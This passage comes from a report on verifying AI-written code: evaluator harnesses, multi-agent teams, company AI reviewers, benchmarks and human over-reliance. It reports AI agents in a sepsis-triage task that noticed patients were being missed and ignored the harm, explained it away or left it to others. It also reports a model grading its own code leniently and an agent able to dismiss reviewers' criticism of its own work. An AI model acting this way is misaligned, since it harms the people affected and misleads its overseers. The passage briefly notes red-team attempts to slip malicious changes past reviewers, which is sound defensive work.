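Prabaker and Wilson call the full harness an expensive experiment and recommend it mainly for new applications. They named no internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. Its harness also has a planner, a worker and a reviewer, but the instructions are to start with a single worker and add structure "only when a test shows it helps". The reviewer, however, is always the last step before submission and must be "strict, not a rubber-stamp".

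Anthropic's advice for its newer models points in two directions:

| Guide | Advice on checking |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Remove instructions to verify with a subagent, and older harness steps that add separate verification |
| Claude Fable 5 | On long tasks, have subagents with a fresh context check the work against the specification at regular intervals |

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, and that removing extra checking steps saves money "with no loss in quality". It also suggests telling the model not to use subagents to double-check itself. This advice presumably still applies to the later Opus 5.5, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* doesn't list verification among the differences between the two models. But Anthropic recommends separate verifiers in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* because they "tend to outperform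 self-critique", and its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says existing Fable 5 prompts should work well unchanged.

The length of the task may explain most of the difference. The Fable guide covers runs that last hours or days, and Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends an independent check more strongly the longer the agent works unattended. The Opus 5 guide warns against adding a check to every non-trivial task. The Fable and Opus 5 guides still conflict for a long task on Opus 5, and neither gives numbers. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for these models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. That shows how quickly old instructions can become unnecessary, but it isn't a test of separate evaluators.

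Opus 5.5's tests of its own work in FeatureArc were uninformative, and it reviewed its own code leniently in BOBA. These results give some reason to doubt that frequent self-checking is enough. They give just as much reason to doubt that a separate evaluator is enough if it does nothing more than the generator would.

Anthropic has also turned the separate evaluator into a product. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature that lets developers write down what success looks like and uses a grader to score the agent's output. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader works in its own context window and reports which criteria the work failed, and the agent tries again. Developers still have to write the criteria, which in Rajasekaran's system helped even before the evaluator gave any feedback.

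### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

One risk of dividing work among agents is that an agent with a narrow job may assume the overall result is somebody else's concern. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders built one part each. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

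In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even if everyone else was discharged, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the goals, and the researchers measured how many sepsis cases the program caught.

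With the stronger models, teams caught far fewer than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model with a small gap on one task can have a large gap on another. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

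The researchers had a language model read the logs of every run to check whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents did. Some coders saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychologists' studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

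They then tried several remedies. The table shows the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
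| Team with both lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. Naming one closed the gap on the sepsis task on average, though not with every model, and had almost no effect on the recommender. Using the lead and the specification together worked most reliably. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not close the sepsis gap.

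On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to about 4 when the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. They observed these three behaviours without controlling them, so the comparison can't prove that skipped tests caused the gap. On the recommender, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the advantage. The scores also reflect a choice between safety and cost, since a program that treats every patient would get a perfect safety score and fail completely on cost.

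Srinivasan and colleagues tried requiring a reviewer to approve each coder's part, but this did not reliably bring teams back to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer assigned to one part may share the coder's narrow view of the job, and approving eight parts separately does not test the finished program.

Rajasekaran's harness avoids some of this, because one generator builds the entire application and the evaluator has to operate it. The arrangement could still lead a generator to leave testing to the evaluator, and an evaluator that follows the contract closely may ignore faults outside it. Rajasekaran had the generator assess its own work before each handover, but did not publish a comparison of how much it tested with and without an evaluator.

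A safety lead also differs from Rajasekaran's evaluator because it can repair the faults it finds without waiting for another agent to accept responsibility for them. But once it has edited the program, it is partly judging its own work, so a team that wants an independent verdict would need another agent to run the final test.

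## AI reviewers on real code changes

On a working project, an AI reviewer usually examines a pull request that a person or another agent has opened. It posts its findings as comments beside the relevant lines, and the author decides what to do about them. Nobody knows in advance where the defects are, so companies mostly measure how people respond to the comments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, have published figures on their AI reviewers. All three sell the tools they describe and chose which figures to publish.

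### What the reviewer receives

Many earlier AI reviewers were given only the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes, with perhaps a little surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a reviewer that can also search the whole repository and run code. In the paper's tests, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

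Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step checks their findings against how the code actually behaves. The system then removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity. Anthropic reports that a review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15–25.

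Cognition deliberately withholds the coding agent's context from its reviewer, Devin Review. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, says the reviewer works best this way, starting from the diff and looking up whatever else it needs. Like Song, Yan attributes this to the shorter context, and adds that a reviewer without the specification can question an insecure design that the user asked for. Yan gives no measurements of the advantage, and Song's corrected experiment found only a small and uncertain one.

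The reviewer hasn't seen the user's request, so Devin uses the user's instructions to filter the review findings before acting on them. This prevents unnecessary work, but it also lets Devin reject criticism of code it wrote.

### What the companies report

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the reviewer finds | Comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud | Substantive comments on 54% of pull requests, up from 16% before its introduction | An average of 2 bugs per pull request by Devin, about 58% of them severe |
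| Comments that led to a code change | 52.7% | Not published | Not published |
| False alarms | No rate in the text, but over 80% of reactions to comments were positive | Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect | Not published |
| Human-written and AI-written changes | Authors acted on 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% on Codex's | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI's comparison is relevant to self-review because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The lower figure for Codex's changes could mean that the reviewer comments less usefully on its own model's code. It could also mean that Codex makes fewer mistakes worth correcting, or that people pay less attention to comments on code they didn't write.

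Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known issues the reviewer found with different amounts of computation. It consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and the share it found in Codex's code fell faster as computation decreased. This would be consistent with a blind spot shared by Codex and the reviewer, but the issues in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test also covered only issues that people had already confirmed.

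Anthropic's figure of less than 1% counts only the findings that engineers marked as incorrect. If they mark only one false alarm in twenty, the true rate could be almost 20%. Customers can see the acceptance rate for their own reviews on a dashboard, but Anthropic has not published its own acceptance rate.

Cognition's reviewer often finds new bugs when Devin sends the code back. Either the earlier reviews missed them or the fixes introduced them, so one round of review and fixes is often not enough. Yan notes that the repeated rounds can take a long time.

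### Comments acted on and defects prevented

A developer can act on a comment without preventing a defect. The comment may concern a variable name, or a bug that the project's tests would have caught anyway. It may also be wrong, and acting on it can damage working code, as happened with some of Codex's reviews of Claude's contest solutions. The acceptance rate counts all of these as successes. It can also undercount useful comments, since an author may agree that a problem is real but leave it for a later pull request.

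Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret when an agent responds to the comments. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* describes a coding agent that applies fixes automatically before a person opens the pull request. If the agent applies almost every fix a reviewer suggests, even a poor reviewer could have an acceptance rate of nearly 100%.

These reviewers have found serious bugs in individual cases. At Anthropic, a one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its authentication. The reviewer flagged it before the merge, and the engineer later said they would not have caught it alone.

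In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code was meant to do this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent increasingly lost the reasoning behind its choices. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic later gave the pull requests to its reviewer again. With access to the other repositories involved, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

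### The time lost to false alarms

A reviewer can catch more defects by reporting weaker suspicions, but more of its comments will then be wrong. OpenAI chose to miss some defects in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a finding as:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

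Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking the finding, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is any further damage from a wrong one. During training, OpenAI tolerates more false alarms from the model that checks generated code because no developer has to read them.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of how large the trade-off can be. The benchmark contains 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages, with 1,505 valid review comments. Of these, 391 came from the original human reviews. The rest came from AI reviewers, and experienced engineers checked them.

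The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two ways. As an agent in Claude Code, it could explore the repository, and it had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. With only the diff and the pull request's title and description, its precision was 8.7% and its recall 42.9%. The following amounts per pull request follow from those percentages, assuming that each correct comment matches one issue and that a developer needs five minutes to check a comment:

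| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Listed issues found | False alarms | Time spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with repository access | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6 minutes |
| Diff, title and description only | 3.2 | 34 | 2 hours 49 minutes |

The second reviewer finds about 2.5 more issues, and checking all its comments takes about 176 minutes longer, or roughly 71 minutes for each extra issue. That time is not worth spending if the typical issue takes ten minutes to fix later, but it is well worth spending if the issue would take down a payment system. This estimate holds only if the developer reads the 37th comment as carefully as the first. Most developers would probably stop long before that and miss the extra issues.

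As in Song's experiments, the list may omit valid findings, so the false-alarm counts are probably too high. Measured recall may also be too high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a separate study from the one on work reports, point out that a list built partly from AI comments can't show how often AI reviewers miss the same bugs.

The effect of repository access varied by model. GPT-5.2's precision rose only from 7.0% to 9.9% in Claude Code, while its recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better. Automatically adding three similar pieces of code, chosen by text search, to the prompt nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's precision but lowered Claude's from 8.7% to 5.8%.

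Even on issues that required knowledge of other files, Claude found 13.8% of them when run as an agent and 38.6% when given only the diff, mainly because the agent made so few comments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may concentrate on distant files and overlook obvious mistakes in the change itself. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since OpenAI trained its model for review and had people judge the comments.

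### Newer reviewers and confirmed bugs

The models in AACR-Bench date from late 2025, and AI reviewers have improved quickly since. Yang, He and colleagues built a newer test, CRBugBench, from bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. The reviewer gets the repository as it was just before the change, the pull request's description and the proposed code, but no hint that a bug exists.

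Claude Opus 5 named the known bug among its five most important findings in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of those that the original review had missed and people discovered later.

A reviewer gets full credit on this test if one of its first five findings is right, even if the other four are wrong, so the percentages don't measure false alarms. Every task also contains a bug, whereas many real changes don't. On the company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project, and the models can't have seen that code during training, whereas they might have seen some of the open-source projects.

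The reviewers could run the code, but Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its turns. Some agents relied on a misleading description or code comment without checking it. A prompt that encouraged more exploration raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents raised it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Teams may therefore want to try better instructions before paying for more reviewers.

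A reviewer that catches bugs in a benchmark may not improve the finished code. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), one model wrote each patch, a model from another company reviewed it, and the first model decided what to revise. The review changed no hidden-test results across 40 runs on 12 issues. The experiment was small and could not detect improvements that the hidden tests didn't measure.

### Reverts and incidents

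The ideal test of whether AI review prevents defects would be to assign it at random to some pull requests and count the defects that reach users. None of the field evidence here comes from such a test, but several companies have looked at what happened after the code was merged.

Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, says that Anthropic's current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a retrospective estimate, and Clinton doesn't describe how the company made it. The figure is lower than the 64.2% for escaped bugs in CRBugBench, perhaps because bugs that cause incidents are harder to find. Clinton also reports that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Intercom's deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%, but other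 improvements could explain the fall.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger numbers. It describes RADAR, a system that can merge certain changes without human review. Most AI-generated changes must come from an approved source and receive a low risk score from a separate model. An AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. The rules for human-written changes are stricter, and by default only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk qualify.

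RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted (undid) the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of that for other changes. The whole system's results are impressive, but RADAR was designed to select safe changes, so the AI reviewer can't account for the entire difference.

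An example in the paper shows how much the selection could matter. The risk model might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate, and the others at about 0.44 times:

$$\frac{0.6 / 0.1}{0.4 / 0.9} = 13.5$$

The unflagged changes would be more than 13 times as safe before any reviewer had read them. To measure the reviewer's own effect, Meta would have to compare changes of similar risk with and without AI review.

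*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Three other agents did not differ measurably from people. Teams may give agents easier work, which would skew the comparison. The study also did not measure what AI reviewers contributed.

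Review can also become faster without reducing the total workload. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. The number of pull requests and the maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. Maintainers then handled human contributions faster, but changes from bots, mostly simple rule-based programs, took longer to review and merge. The study did not measure defects.

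### Twice as many pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year.

Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Their median size also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces. AI may not explain the whole increase. In a more cautious comparison that allows for changes affecting everybody in the same month, the researchers attribute a rise of about 46% to AI.

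The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of about 1.4, because the total volume of pull requests grew by more than the share of reverts fell. Many problems also never lead to a revert. A developer may repair a bug without undoing the whole change, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. He et al. had no direct data on defects or incidents.

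Over the same period, the company reviewed its code very differently:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares understate the change because the company's total volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many. The number of pull requests with a written human comment also grew, by about two thirds, but far more slowly than the total.

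The revert rate may have stayed stable because AI reviewers made up for the missing human attention, because human review had prevented few reverts, or because better coding models offset weaker review. The study can't separate these explanations, since automated review reached nearly everyone's code at about the same time, including that of developers who didn't use AI.

### Human approval as the last check

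Many teams still rely on a person for final approval, but a recorded approval is now weaker evidence that someone read the code carefully. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the change closely and had nothing to add, while others may have approved it without a close reading because the AI reviewer found no problems.

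If an AI reviewer catches 70% of defects and a person independently catches half of the rest, 15% get through. If the person instead approves whatever the AI reviewer passes, 30% get through, although the project's records still show two reviews. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn about this kind of over-reliance.

AI comments can also direct a careful reviewer's attention to the wrong issues. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more low-severity issues but did not find more high-severity ones. The developers also saved no time and were no more confident in their reviews.

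In open-source projects, human review is also less common where people use AI most heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. For the group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%.

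Requiring a person to approve every change would restore the formal check, but it would not give reviewers more time to read the changes. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with coding output and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Meta's risk score is one way to make that decision. Anthropic divides its code by risk, and some repositories always require human approval. It first runs new AI reviewers on a trial basis, with people checking their comments, and its security team tries to slip malicious changes past them.

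Clinton reports that people at Anthropic also examine a sample of automated approvals, with more weight on risky changes. Such audits can find defects that haven't led to a revert or a complaint, provided the auditor reads the code before seeing the AI's verdict. The samples need to be fairly large. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen approvals and finds no defects, the true defect rate could still be about 3%.
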